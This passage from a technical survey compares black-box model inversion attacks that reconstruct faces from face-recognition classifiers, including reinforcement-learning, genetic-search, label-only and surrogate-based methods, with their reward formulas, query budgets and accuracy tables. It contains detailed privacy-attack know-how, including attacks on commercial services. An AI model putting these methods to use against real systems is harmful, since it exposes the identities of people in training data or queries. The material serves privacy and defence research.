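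RLB-MI does badly against defended classifiers. Li and colleagues tested it on eight, built from two networks trained on VGGFace2 with BiDO, MID, negative label smoothing or transfer learning, and measured success rates of 4% to 18%. White-box PPA reached 35% to 94% on the same classifiers. The shape of the reward may be partly responsible. A defence that makes a classifier overconfident pushes the victim's probability close to 0 on most faces, so failed faces earn similar rewards and the agent can learn little from them.

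### Accuracy against diversity

The diversity factor $\alpha$ is meant for attackers who want several different pictures of the victim. Han and colleagues trained agents with various values of $\alpha$ against the Face.evoLVe classifier for CelebA and used each agent to generate 1,000 images of one person. They measured density, which is high when the reconstructions lie close to real photographs, and coverage, the share of real photographs that have a reconstruction nearby.

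As $\alpha$ rose, coverage rose and attack accuracy fell, while density hardly changed. Accuracy fell because the mixing formula keeps more of the random start as $\alpha$ rises. At $\alpha = 0.97$, a single step keeps 97% of it, so the agent needs a large action to turn an arbitrary face into the victim's. At $\alpha = 0$, the best policy gives nearly the same vector from every start, so 1,000 images show little variety.

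VMI makes the same trade-off through the weight on its divergence term. In RLB-MI, raising $\alpha$ also makes the best action depend on the random start, so the task becomes a real contextual bandit, or a sequential problem if the episode has more than one step. The headline accuracies all come from low values of $\alpha$, so they measure how well the attack finds one good picture per person.

### The decline after too many episodes

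Han and colleagues also tracked attack accuracy as they increased the number of episodes from 1,000 to 40,000. Accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, sooner for datasets with fewer people. It peaked at 25,000 episodes on PubFig83 and 36,000 on FaceScrub, then fell.

They attribute the decline to overfitting, which is plausible because the attacker keeps whichever of the agent's generated images gets the highest confidence score from the target model. More episodes produce more candidates and a better-trained actor, and both raise the chance that the chosen image scores well because of a quirk in the target model. Fewer classes make this easier, since the target label has to outscore fewer others on an odd-looking image. Li and colleagues' distorted faces, which were most common on the dataset with the fewest people, are consistent with this explanation.

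Han and colleagues conclude that the attacker should set the number of episodes to suit the dataset. But a real attacker has no evaluation classifier to show where the peak lies, and the target model's score can't reveal it because the best image's score never falls as the search continues. PPA's check averages the score over random crops of each finished image. Applying it to a handful of candidates would need no private data and only a few hundred more queries.

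### The cost in queries

RLB-MI trains a separate agent for each person it targets. Each time, it starts with a new actor and critic and runs 40,000 episodes, reusing nothing from earlier victims.

The number of queries per person depends on whether repeated calls on the same image are counted. Each episode has one step, in which the algorithm calls the target model on the image from the new state for $r_1$, on the image from the action for $r_2$, and on the image from the new state again for $r_3$.

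- A program that runs these three lines literally, with a query for each, makes 120,000 queries per person. Liu and colleagues use this count.
- A program that saves the confidence vector from the first line and reuses it in the third makes 80,000. Li and colleagues use this one.
- At $\alpha = 0$ the new state and the action are the same vector, so one query per episode is enough, and the total is 40,000.

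The lowest figure is the fairest for the main experiments, and the savings reported for competing methods over RLB-MI look larger when measured against the higher figures. Choosing the final image need not take extra queries, because the attacker can store every score during training.

Even 40,000 queries per person is a lot for a paid service. Li and colleagues put the price of a commercial face recognition query at $0.001 or more, so the attack would cost at least $40 per person, or $40,000 for all 1,000 people in the CelebA classifier. They also note that a provider can easily spot a long run of similar faces and cut the attacker off. The query budget is at least known in advance, whereas BREP-MI cannot start until random sampling has produced an image that the target model already assigns to the victim, which may never happen for some people.

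In the CelebA tests, the target model answers each query with 1,000 probabilities, but the reward uses only the victim's and the highest of the others. The attack discards the other 998, which are the same face's scores for other people, and then trains the next agent from scratch on another 40,000 images. An attacker who saved these scores could start each new search from faces that already resemble the next victim, or distil a surrogate model from the whole collection.

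## Later reinforcement-learning attacks and the searches they compete with

Two later attacks keep RLB-MI's basic loop, in which an agent proposes latent vectors and is rewarded based on the target model's outputs. The main competing attacks search a generator's inputs without an agent, and one of them needs only a small fraction of the queries.

### DBB-MI: two agents and a distribution

Bao, Wei and colleagues (2024) argue in *Distributional Black-Box Model Inversion Attack with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a search for one latent vector usually finds a mediocre one. Their attack, DBB-MI, looks for a Gaussian distribution of latent vectors, as KED-MI does, but uses only confidence vectors to guide the search. One agent chooses the mean $\mu$ of each latent number and another chooses the spread $\sigma$.

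Each round starts from a random $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$. The agents see both and propose $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$. RLB-MI's mixing rule then gives $\mu_{t+1} = \alpha\mu_t + (1-\alpha)\mu_a$, and likewise for $\sigma$. The attacker draws latent vectors from four distributions and takes the log-probability of the chosen person $y$ for each resulting image:

$$r_{t+1}: z \sim N(\mu_{t+1}, \sigma_{t+1}^2), \qquad r_a: z \sim N(\mu_a, \sigma_a^2)$$

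$$r_\mu: z \sim N(\mu_{t+1}, \sigma_t^2), \qquad r_\sigma: z \sim N(\mu_t, \sigma_{t+1}^2)$$

Each agent's reward is a shared part $S$ plus a term of its own, with weights $w_1$ to $w_4$:

$$S = w_2 r_a + w_1 r_{t+1} + w_4 r_c$$

$$R_\mu = S + w_3 r_\mu, \qquad R_\sigma = S + w_3 r_\sigma$$

In the shared part, $r_{t+1}$ and $r_a$ score the agents' joint result. The $r_\mu$ term scores the new mean with the old spread, so the mean agent gets credit only for its own change, and $r_\sigma$ does the same for the spread agent. The remaining shared term, $r_c = \max(\varepsilon, -\log T_y)$, is meant to penalise images that look nothing like the target. It grows as the image gets worse, so it works as a penalty only if $w_4$ is negative, but Bao and colleagues do not give the weights.

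The agents learn with MADDPG, a multi-agent version of DDPG. Each agent has its own critic, which receives both agents' actions during training. Without the spread agent's actions, the mean agent's critic couldn't account for changes in reward that the spread agent caused. Against the VGG16 classifier, MADDPG scored 85.8%, compared with 34.1% for agents that learn independently (IQL) and 46.2% for agents that maximise one shared value (VDN). But IQL and VDN are at a disadvantage here because they were designed for choosing from a short list of actions. A single agent that proposes both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ would have been a more informative control.

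Nothing in the reward favours a wide distribution, so the optimal distribution has zero spread around the best vector. Wang and colleagues criticised the same gap in KED-MI. In practice some spread remains, and Bao and colleagues show several faces of the same person with different hair, lighting and expressions.

The table gives attack accuracy in per cent, as Bao and colleagues measured it.

| Private data | Target model | Public data | KED-MI | RLB-MI | DBB-MI |
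|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | VGG16 | CelebA | 68.4 | 64.2 | 85.8 |
| CelebA | ResNet-152 | CelebA | 82.6 | 81.2 | 89.8 |
| CelebA | Face.evoLVe | CelebA | 76.6 | 80.4 | 91.6 |
| PubFig83 | Face.evoLVe | PubFig83 | 38.0 | 40.0 | 56.0 |
| FaceScrub | Face.evoLVe | FaceScrub | 35.5 | 42.0 | 37.5 |
| CelebA | Face.evoLVe | FFHQ | 40.8 | 40.2 | 53.2 |
| PubFig83 | Face.evoLVe | FFHQ | 34.0 | 36.0 | 70.0 |
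| FaceScrub | Face.evoLVe | FFHQ | 31.5 | 35.5 | 49.0 |

The comparison with RLB-MI is fair in most respects. Both attacks use the same generator, data and evaluation classifier, and RLB-MI's CelebA scores are within about three points of those Han and colleagues published. Bao and colleagues also count a success only when the target model agrees with the evaluation classifier. The 33.6% improvement they report is relative and amounts to 21.6 percentage points on VGG16.

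DBB-MI uses more queries than RLB-MI, however. It runs for 40,000 rounds and scores at least four different images in each, or at least 160,000 queries per person, while RLB-MI uses 40,000 in its main setting. More queries would probably not have let RLB-MI match DBB-MI, since RLB-MI's accuracy levels off and then falls as the number of episodes increases. Still, DBB-MI's advantage with an equal number of queries is unknown.

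The main scores may also depend on picking the best of several generated images. Bao and colleagues drew 500 images from the final distribution for each of 200 people, and 68% of the distributions produced the right person more than half the time. Even if those distributions produced the right person every time and the rest did so exactly half the time, the average would be 84%, below every CelebA score in the first three rows.

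### PPO-MI: a familiar transition and a strange reward

*PPO-MI* (Shou, 2025) replaces soft actor-critic with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO collects a batch of trials with the current policy, updates the policy on them, and then discards the batch. It keeps training stable by limiting how far each update can move the policy. RLB-MI reuses each query about 256 times, so PPO is a surprising choice for an attack limited mainly by the number of queries.

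The attack's "momentum-based" state transition is RLB-MI's mixing formula under another name. The reward is new:

$$R = 2\cdot\mathbf{1}[T(G(s_t)) = y] + 2\cdot\mathbf{1}[T(G(a_t)) = y] + 8\beta\cdot\mathbf{1}[T(G(s_t)) \neq T(G(a_t))]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $T(\cdot)$ is the predicted label. The last term is an exploration bonus that the agent receives when the target model gives the state and the action different labels. Shou does not give a value for $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the rewards are as follows.

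| State and action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both show the chosen person | 4 |
| Only one shows the chosen person | 10 |
| Neither does, and their labels differ | 8 |
| Neither does, and their labels match | 0 |

An agent trained on these numbers would learn to avoid getting both images right unless $\beta$ is below 0.25. RLB-MI also uses the weights 2, 2 and 8, but its 8 multiplies a term for scoring higher as the victim than as the closest other identity, which does steer the agent towards the victim. PPO-MI's reward also ignores confidence, so a face that is almost classified as the victim earns no more than one that is far from it. PPO-MI may succeed anyway because it keeps the best-scoring latent vector it has found.

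Shou reports higher accuracy than RLB-MI against all three CelebA classifiers: 72.6% against 64.8% for VGG16, 82.3% against 78.9% for ResNet-152, and 79.7% against 77.4% for Face.evoLVe. The margins are 2.8 points on PubFig83 and 5.4 on FaceScrub. Shou ran each experiment three times but doesn't report how much these scores varied.

The experimental conditions are unclear. Shou uses one StyleGAN2 generator for all the generative attacks, which would make the comparison fair in that respect, but describes no separate evaluation classifier. Shou gives a query budget of 20,000 for PPO-MI and 40,000 for RLB-MI in one place, but elsewhere runs both attacks for 40,000 episodes. Each step of PPO-MI submits two images, so 40,000 episodes would take at least 80,000 queries. The claim that PPO-MI halves RLB-MI's queries is therefore unsupported.

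With FFHQ as public data and PubFig83 as private data, PPO-MI scores 85.3% and RLB-MI 37.9%. This is the largest reported gain but also the least reliable. The GMI and KED-MI scores listed beside them, 28% and 88%, are identical to those that Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured on their own classifier in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*. Han and colleagues got only 30% from KED-MI in the same setting, so the PPO-MI and RLB-MI scores may come from classifiers that differ greatly in how hard they are to attack.

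### MIRROR: a genetic search

*MIRROR* (An, Tao and colleagues, 2022), the black-box baseline in most of these comparisons, searches the space of StyleGAN's intermediate vector $w$, where similar faces lie close together. But the values of $w$ follow an irregular distribution, and an unconstrained search soon reaches vectors that produce distorted faces.

MIRROR, by An and colleagues, keeps its search close to the values of $w$ that StyleGAN normally produces. StyleGAN's last step in computing $w$ is a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Just before this step, each number roughly follows a Gaussian distribution. MIRROR therefore undoes the leaky ReLU, clips each number to within one standard deviation of its mean, and applies the leaky ReLU again. For a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an entry of −0.5 becomes −2.5, which MIRROR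 clips to −1 and turns back into −0.2.

The black-box version then runs a genetic algorithm:

1. The attacker generates many random faces, queries the target model, and keeps the vectors with the highest scores for the chosen person as the first generation.
2. The best vector passes unchanged into the next generation.
3. For each remaining place, the algorithm picks two parents with probability proportional to their scores. If the parents score 0.6 and 0.2, the child takes each of its numbers from the better parent with probability 0.75.
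4. The algorithm changes some of the child's numbers at random, clips the result as above, and queries the target model for its score.

The search repeats steps 2 to 4 until the score passes a threshold or the budget runs out. It uses one number per query, the chosen person's probability.

An and colleagues also attacked two commercial services, Microsoft's Azure face recognition and Clarifai. They uploaded photographs of eight people to each service and then inverted the resulting classifier. Both services assigned every reconstruction to the right person, and another classifier did so for more than half of them. The attack on Azure took about 2,000 queries and triggered no visible alarm. With only eight people, many random faces are already close to the right class, so the result is little evidence of how well the attack would work on a service trained on thousands.

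They also tried picking the highest-scoring face from a large random sample, without any search. This beat the earlier attacks in most of their tests, but MIRROR did even better.

### BREP-MI: finding a direction from labels

Kahla and colleagues dropped confidence scores altogether. Their attack, BREP-MI, assumes that the most typical face of a person lies deep inside that person's region of latent space, far from the boundary where the label changes. It starts from a latent vector $z$ that the target model already assigns to the chosen person and samples $N = 32$ points on a sphere of radius $R$ around it. The labels of those points give an estimated direction:

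$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Phi(z + R u_n)\, u_n, \qquad z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\hat{g}$$

The $u_n$ are random vectors of length 1, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Phi$ is 0 if the target model assigns the point to the chosen person and −1 if the point fails this test. Each point that fails pushes $z$ away from itself. For example, if one point is tested in each of four directions in two dimensions and only the right-hand one fails, $\hat{g}$ is (−0.25, 0) and $z$ moves left.

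When all 32 points on the sphere have the right label, the attack multiplies $R$ by 1.3 and continues. It stops if this does not happen for 1,000 iterations.

Kahla and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier the estimated direction approaches the true gradient as the radius $R$ grows. For a curved boundary, the estimate improves up to some radius and then gets worse, which fits their measurements on a CelebA classifier. Of the points that reached radius 2, a separate classifier recognised 23% as the right person. This rose to 80% at radius 12.6, which 71% of the targets reached, and fell to 60% at radius 21.2, which under 2% reached. Overall accuracy was 75.7%, and runs from other random starting points gave 76.3% and 75.7%.

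Reconstructing one person took 10,000 to 16,000 queries. An attacker who waits for the stopping rule uses more, since the 1,000 failed iterations that trigger it take 32,000 queries alone.

BREP-MI's weakness is that it needs a starting face that the classifier already identifies as the target. Random sampling usually finds one when the classifier covers 1,000 people, but often fails when it covers many more. Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that distinguishes the 8,631 people in VGGFace2. Of 20,000 random faces from a CelebA generator, the classifier assigned none to 66% of these people. After 40,000 faces, more than half still had none, so BREP-MI could not begin an attack on them.

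### SMILE: a surrogate for the start, a generic search for the finish

Li and colleagues interpret those numbers differently. Random faces have a long-tailed distribution over the classes, with many faces in a few classes and none in most. An ordinary surrogate trained on such data learns little beyond the popular classes. Doubling the sample mostly adds faces to classes that already have many.

The SMILE attack submits only 2,500 random faces and trains a surrogate designed for this imbalance. The surrogate starts as a face recogniser already trained on other people, and SMILE retrains only its last layers because retraining the whole network on so few examples would make it much less accurate. In one test with the CelebA generator, retraining the whole network cut the surrogate's accuracy on private photographs from 2.6% to 0.4%.

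Three copies of the last layers are trained together, with a loss that pushes their predictions apart so that they make different mistakes. Each copy learns to match the target's confidence vectors and, with less weight, its top labels.

SMILE also gives more weight to faces from rare classes. It counts how often each person appears among the ten highest scores of any face. With 2,500 faces and 8,631 people, this gives about three mentions per person, far better coverage than top labels alone. The weight of a face whose top class has $c$ mentions is

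$$W = \frac{1-0.9}{1 - 0.9^{\,c+1}}$$

A class mentioned once gets a weight of 0.53, and a class mentioned 50 times gets 0.10. With the FFHQ generator, these changes together raised the surrogate's accuracy from 6.8% to 20.5%. Plain distillation on 10,000 faces reached 12.7%.

The surrogate is only 20% accurate, but it just has to supply a starting point. SMILE runs MIRROR's white-box version against it, which needs no queries to the target, and then refines the result against the real target with 1,000 queries per person. The refinement uses NGOpt, which chooses a gradient-free optimiser to suit the problem. Here it selected an evolution strategy that repeatedly alters its best vector and keeps improvements. The refinement clips each latent number to 1.7 standard deviations instead of one, leaving more room to correct the surrogate's errors.

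Li and colleagues attacked 49 people per classifier, using networks that take much larger images than the 64 by 64 pixels of the earlier tests. The table gives attack accuracy in per cent. SMILE's range covers six surrogate architectures (two for VGGFace2). PPA is the white-box reference.

| Private data, target model | Generator | PPA | MIRROR | RLB-MI | SMILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace, VGG16 | CelebA | 98.0 | 59.2 | 71.4 | 70.1–72.1 |
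| VGGFace, VGG16 with batch norm. | CelebA | 100 | 57.1 | 71.4 | 63.3–72.1 |
| VGGFace2, ResNet-50 | CelebA | 100 | 24.5 | 42.9 | 39.5–44.2 |
| VGGFace2, InceptionV1 | CelebA | 93.9 | 26.5 | 40.8 | 41.5–50.3 |
| CASIA, InceptionV1 | CelebA | 77.6 | 28.6 | 16.3 | 37.7–47.6 |
| CASIA, SphereFace | CelebA | 57.1 | 16.3 | 0 | 39.5–51.7 |
| VGGFace, VGG16 | FFHQ | 100 | 59.2 | 67.4 | 72.8–81.0 |
| VGGFace, VGG16 with batch norm. | FFHQ | 98.0 | 61.2 | 61.2 | 56.5–75.4 |
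| VGGFace2, ResNet-50 | FFHQ | 98.0 | 44.9 | 63.3 | 68.7–74.2 |
| VGGFace2, InceptionV1 | FFHQ | 100 | 55.1 | 71.4 | 79.6–89.8 |
| CASIA, InceptionV1 | FFHQ | 85.7 | 46.9 | 53.1 | 49.4–64.6 |
| CASIA, SphereFace | FFHQ | 59.2 | 22.5 | 16.3 | 38.4–58.5 |

SMILE beats MIRROR in almost every comparison. Its lead over RLB-MI is less consistent, and in five rows RLB-MI's score falls inside SMILE's range. A single success changes a score by two points, so several of these differences are noise. SMILE's clearest wins are on CASIA, the dataset with the most people.

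The distance scores are consistent with the earlier suspicion that RLB-MI's accuracy is inflated. On both VGGFace2 classifiers, RLB-MI's accuracy is 14 to 18 points higher than MIRROR's, but MIRROR's reconstructions are closer to the private photographs by KNN distance.

SMILE's surrogate can also be used in label-only attacks. Li and colleagues trained it on only the labels for 2,500 faces, then attacked the people to whom the classifier most often assigned random faces. The attack reached 16% to 39% accuracy against the two VGGFace2 classifiers. These people are the easiest targets, and the attack works poorly on the rest.

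### What a query buys

The table compares the query budgets. The counts for the reinforcement-learning attacks assume that the attacker never submits the same image twice. Those for MIRROR and SMILE come from Li and colleagues.

| Attack | Queries shared by all victims | Queries per person | Total for 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBB-MI | none | 160,000 | 8 million |
| PPO-MI | none | at least 80,000 | at least 4 million |
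| RLB-MI | none | 40,000 | 2 million |
| MIRROR | 100,000 | 20,000 | 1.1 million |
| BREP-MI | random faces until each victim has a start | 10,000 to 16,000 | 0.5 to 0.8 million, plus the starts |
| SMILE | 2,500 | 1,000 | 52,500 |

The claim that SMILE needs about 5% of its rivals' queries matches its comparison with MIRROR for 50 people. SMILE needs nearly 9% as many queries as RLB-MI for one person, at the lower query count, and under 3% as many for 50 people.

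SMILE's advantage is even larger in accuracy per query. Against a ResNet-50 trained on VGGFace2, with the FFHQ generator and 49 victims, SMILE uses about 1,500 queries per successful reconstruction, MIRROR about 49,000 and RLB-MI about 63,000.

Some of SMILE's advantage comes from starting with a face recogniser trained on thousands of other people, which MIRROR and RLB-MI do not use. Such networks are free to download, so it is realistic to assume an attacker has one for faces, but this may not be true for rarer kinds of private data. It is also unclear how much the surrogate and the optimiser each contribute. Li and colleagues plot search paths that start closer to the victim with the surrogate's help, but they do not report accuracy for the same optimiser starting from the best random face.

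*Exploring Model Inversion Attacks in the Black-box Setting* (2023) tested several optimisers for generic searches in one framework. It found that an adaptive hill-climbing method was the most efficient and an evolutionary method was the most effective.

A learned policy did better in one comparison, when Li and colleagues attacked classifiers protected by the MID defence. This defence adds random noise to the model's computation at inference, which disrupted NGOpt so badly that they used only the surrogate's images for SMILE. With the FFHQ generator, RLB-MI scored 40.8% and 26.5% on the two defended classifiers, against 28.6% and 6.1% for SMILE. RLB-MI's critic is fitted to thousands of noisy scores, which averages out some of the noise, whereas a search that keeps the best-scoring candidate can be misled by a single score inflated by noise.

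Otherwise the evidence favours a surrogate followed by a short gradient-free search. RLB-MI beats MIRROR in eight of the twelve high-resolution tests, so learning from past queries has some value. But a surrogate also learns from past queries, and it learns about every person at once, whereas RLB-MI, DBB-MI and PPO-MI start from scratch for each person. A fair test of the policy itself would give an agent SMILE's starting points and the same limit of 1,000 queries.

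None of these attacks matches a strong white-box one. PPA scores higher than SMILE in every row of the table. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) questions earlier reports that black-box attacks beat white-box ones, because those comparisons used GMI and KED-MI on small images and newer high-resolution white-box attacks would probably do better.

### Black-box access in 2026

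An attacker who holds the model may still need a black-box search, because many deployed networks use 8-bit integers and rounding to integers has a slope of zero almost everywhere. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) ran the white-box attack PLG-MI against 8-bit classifiers of palm images. The gradient was zero for a vision transformer and unavailable for a ResNet-50. MIRROR and BREP-MI avoid this problem because they never use the target's gradients.

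*Robust Privacy* (2026) points out that query-based attacks work because small changes to an image change the model's confidence or label. It proposes a defence that hides these effects by keeping the released prediction constant within a neighbourhood of each query.

Other black-box work from 2026 attacks face templates, the lists of numbers that a recognition system stores for enrolled people. In both *LBFTI* (2026) and *GMoE-FTI* (2026), the attacker submits face images to the system, collects their templates, and trains a network to turn a template back into a face. Once the network is trained, the attacker needs no new search for each victim, but must first obtain the victim's template, for example from a leaked database.

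## Inversion networks trained with supervision

*LBFTI* and *GMoE-FTI* rely on inversion networks, which turn a model's output into an image without any search. Computer vision researchers built the first of these networks to see what a classifier's layers retain about an image. They trained them on the classifier's own training data, which an attacker lacks. *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (Yang, Chang and Liang, 2019), which later appeared as *Neural Network Inversion in Adversarial Setting via Background Knowledge Alignment*, showed that public images can be used instead.

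### Learning the reverse mapping

The attacker submits each public image $a$ to the target model $T$, records the confidence vector, and trains the inversion network $G$ to recover the image from the vector. Training minimises the squared difference between the pixels:

$$\min_G \; \mathbb{E}_a \left\lVert G(\mathrm{trunc}_m(T(a))) - a \right\rVert_2^2$$

The function $\mathrm{trunc}_m$ keeps the $m$ largest entries of the vector and sets the rest to zero. With $m = 2$, for example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06, 0.04) becomes (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0, 0).

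An attacker is likely to see only part of a classifier's output. A classifier with thousands of classes usually returns only its top five or ten scores, and a user who posts a result online may share even fewer. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on full score vectors and then gave it truncated ones, it produced meaningless images. Truncating the training vectors to the length the attacker expects fixed this.

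They also convert the probabilities back into logits, up to a constant that the network learns. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 differ by less than 0.01, but their logarithms differ by 4.6, so the conversion makes the small scores easier to use.

Their main target classifier identified the 530 people in FaceScrub from greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, with a test accuracy of 85.7%. The public data came from CelebA. They removed the 296 celebrities who appear in both collections, which left 195,727 images of 9,881 people. In other runs the inversion network learned from FaceScrub photographs that the classifier had not trained on, or from CIFAR10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles.

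The reconstructions were best with FaceScrub, nearly as recognisable with CelebA, and poor with CIFAR10. In a similar test with handwritten digits, the classifier was trained on five digits and the inversion network on the other five. The inversion network still produced fairly good images of most of the digits it had not been trained on. Yang and colleagues support these findings almost entirely with sample images. They report no attack accuracy and no test with human judges, so "recognisable" is their own judgement.

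They do give reconstruction errors for a different attacker, a dishonest developer who trains the classifier and the inversion network together so that the confidence vectors retain more of the image. On FaceScrub this lowered the average error on test photographs from 0.107 to 0.0085 and the classifier's accuracy from 78.3% to 76.8%. Leaving the classifier unchanged and adding CelebA to the inversion network's training data worked just as well, with an error of 0.0083.

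The high error of 0.107 came from an inversion network trained only on the classifier's own training photographs. The error was probably high because a classifier is nearly certain about photographs it was trained on, so its output vectors for them are almost all zeros and contain little information about the image. Faces of people the classifier wasn't trained on get more varied scores, so an inversion network can learn more from them.

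### Why the faces come out blurred

Squared error determines what the best possible inversion network returns. Suppose that $n$ public images $a_1, \dots, a_n$ all have the same truncated vector $v$. The network sees only $v$, so it must give one image $g$ for all of them. Their total error splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert g - a_i \rVert^2 = n\,\lVert g - \bar{a} \rVert^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert a_i - \bar{a} \rVert^2$$

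Here $\bar{a}$ is the pixel-by-pixel average of the images. The second part doesn't depend on $g$, and the first is zero only when $g = \bar{a}$. The best network therefore returns the average of all public images that share the vector:

$$G^*(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[a \mid \mathrm{trunc}_m(T(a)) = v\right]$$

Suppose photographs of two strangers, one facing left and the other right, produce the same vector. At some pixel beside the nose, the first photograph has a brightness of 0.9 and the second 0.1. If the network outputs 0.5, its total squared error at that pixel is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. If it reproduces the first photograph exactly, the error is 0 + 0.64 = 0.64. The network therefore minimizes its error by averaging the two faces, although no photograph looks like that average. A network that returned a sharp image, picked at random from those that fit the vector, would always have twice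 the expected squared error of one that returned the blurred average.

Two photographs rarely get exactly the same 530 scores. In practice, though, the network averages over images with similar scores, because its output changes smoothly with its input and it is trained on a limited number of examples.

Yang and colleagues' network reconstructed one test photograph of a face in profile as a frontal face when it received the top 10 or 50 scores, and as a profile when it received 100. They attribute this to truncation, which they say reduces overfitting and aligns the network with frontal faces. A simpler explanation is that a few scores contain almost no information about pose, so the network returns the average pose, which is frontal.

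The averaging also explains why reconstructions resemble the public data, since the averaged images are all public and none shows the victim. The victim's features appear only because the target model tends to give similar scores to people who look alike. Details the scores don't determine, such as lighting or background, come from the public images.

*Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes a related problem with squared error. The details that identify a person often involve only small pixel differences, so a network can lower its error faster by getting everything else right. To address this, the paper adds a semantic loss and includes adversarial examples in the inversion network's training data.

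### Reconstructing a photograph or a person

An inversion network in its basic form needs the confidence vector of the victim's own photograph, whereas a latent search needs only a class name. Few attackers can get that vector without also getting the photograph, since whoever runs the service receives both. The realistic cases are those in which an attacker can get the scores but not the photograph. Yang and colleagues give the example of websites that rate a face's beauty or guess its age, whose users share the scores on social media. Another example would be logs that keep predictions but delete images.

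*SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use model explanations, points out that reconstructing a query is a risk even if the model never memorised the query. A defence that stops a classifier from memorising its training photographs would therefore not necessarily protect the people who use the classifier.

Yang and colleagues also adapted their network to work from a class name. They trained it on vectors that keep only the top score, then fed it a vector with a 1 for the chosen person and 0 for everyone else. It returned a frontal face for each person, even where the private photographs varied in angle and lighting. By the averaging argument, such a face is roughly a blend of the strangers whom the classifier most readily mistakes for that person. It is also an extrapolation. In the experiments on premature saturation, an undefended face classifier gave strangers an average top score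 of only 0.42, so the network sees few training examples with a top score near 1.

| Attack | What the attacker must have for each victim | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Latent search | The class name | A typical picture of the person |
| Inversion network | The confidence vector of one photograph | An approximation of that photograph |
| Inversion network fed a single 1 | The class name | A blend of similar-looking strangers |
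| Template inversion | The template stored for the person | A face that the recogniser matches to the template |

### The comparison with RLB-MI

Han and colleagues used an inversion network as a baseline for RLB-MI. On CelebA, the network's attack accuracy was 4% to 11%, while RLB-MI reached 66% to 80%. The comparison is fair for an attacker who knows only a name and wants a picture that a classifier will recognise. The network scores low because it produces a blurred average, which suits that purpose poorly. Its accuracy is still well above the 0.1% that random faces would get with 1,000 people.

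The comparison is a poor measure of how much a confidence vector reveals about the photograph that produced it. Attack accuracy rewards any picture of the right person, whether or not it recovers the pose or expression of the particular image. The evaluation classifier was also trained on sharp photographs and may misclassify a blurred face that a friend would recognise. That may explain why the inversion network scored 0% on PubFig83 despite matching RLB-MI's KNN distance.

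Yang and colleagues also had six times as many public images as the original attack did, and their classifier had about half as many classes.

The comparison leaves out the number of queries, which is much lower for the inversion network. It needs one query for each public image, or 30,000 for the public part of CelebA, and the same queries serve for every victim. RLB-MI uses at least 40,000 queries per person, or 40 million for all 1,000. The inversion network, at 4% to 11% accuracy, uses roughly 270 to 750 queries per successful reconstruction, while RLB-MI uses 50,000 to 61,000. However, the attacker can't choose which people the network succeeds on, so needing fewer queries helps only an attacker who will accept anyone's face.

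### More or less information

If the inversion network returns an average of the images that share a target model output, a more detailed output should leave fewer images to average and give a sharper result. Experiments support this. Some services explain a prediction with a heat map of the parts of the image that mattered most to it. *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (2021), by Zhao and colleagues, trained inversion networks that receive this map along with the confidence vector. These networks reconstructed images much better than networks that received the vector alone.

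The gain makes sense because a heat map has the same layout as the photograph, so it can show where the eyes are and which way the head faces. Confidence scores reveal almost nothing about either. According to *SoK*, the risk grows when the service releases separate maps for many classes. Zhao and colleagues also improved reconstructions from classifiers that offer no explanations, by training a surrogate that does and using its maps. The surrogate's maps can't contain more information about the photograph than the target's output does, so this gain probably comes from giving the inversion network that information in a form it can use more easily.

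Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, went the other way and attacked classifiers that return only a label. They rebuild a confidence vector as follows:

1. The attacker collects images of the victim's class, adds Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$, and records the share $\mu$ that the target model now misclassifies.
2. The attacker converts that error rate into a distance from the decision boundary, $d = -\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The more noise the images withstand, the further they are from the boundary.
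3. The attacker trains a simple linear classifier to separate this class from other images. The length of its weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ turns the distance into a confidence score, $h = 1/(1 + \exp(-d\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert))$.
4. The victim's class gets $h$, and the other classes share the remainder equally.

With $\sigma = 1$ and an error rate of 16%, the distance is about 1. If $\mathbf{w}$ has length 1.5, the score is 0.82, and in a ten-class problem each of the other nine classes gets 0.02. The distance formula is exact only for a linear classifier, so for a deep network the score is an estimate.

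The table gives the mean squared error of the reconstructions when the inversion network receives different inputs. Lower is better.

| Input to the network | FaceScrub | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Full confidence vector | 0.179 | 0.301 |
| Top score only | 0.219 | 0.358 |
| Score rebuilt from labels | 0.221 | 0.362 |
| Label alone, as a 1 among zeros | 0.297 | 0.416 |

The error rises as the input contains less information, as expected from the averaging argument. The rebuilt score works almost as well as the real top score, so hiding that score protects very little.

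The attack is less alarming than this suggests, because the attacker already has photographs of the victims. For FaceScrub, Ye and colleagues assume about 20 of each person, mostly in profile, whereas the usual test gives the attacker no photograph of anyone in the private data. On CelebA, all the methods in the table returned generic faces with no recognisable gender or identity. Ye and colleagues attribute this to a poorly trained target model, which had only about 20 images per person. Whatever the cause, a network that can't tell the classes apart will minimise its error by returning the average of all the faces, which is what they saw.

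Squared error also favours these networks as an evaluation metric, because they are trained to minimise it. A sharp picture of the right person in a different pose can have a higher squared error than a blurry image.

### Synthetic public data and labelled data

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, replaced the public images with synthetic ones. They used Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, to generate pictures of each class and kept those that the target model classified correctly. They then added noisy copies, increasing the noise until the target model's predicted label changed, and removed images whose confidence vectors were outliers. They trained the inversion network on the remaining images.

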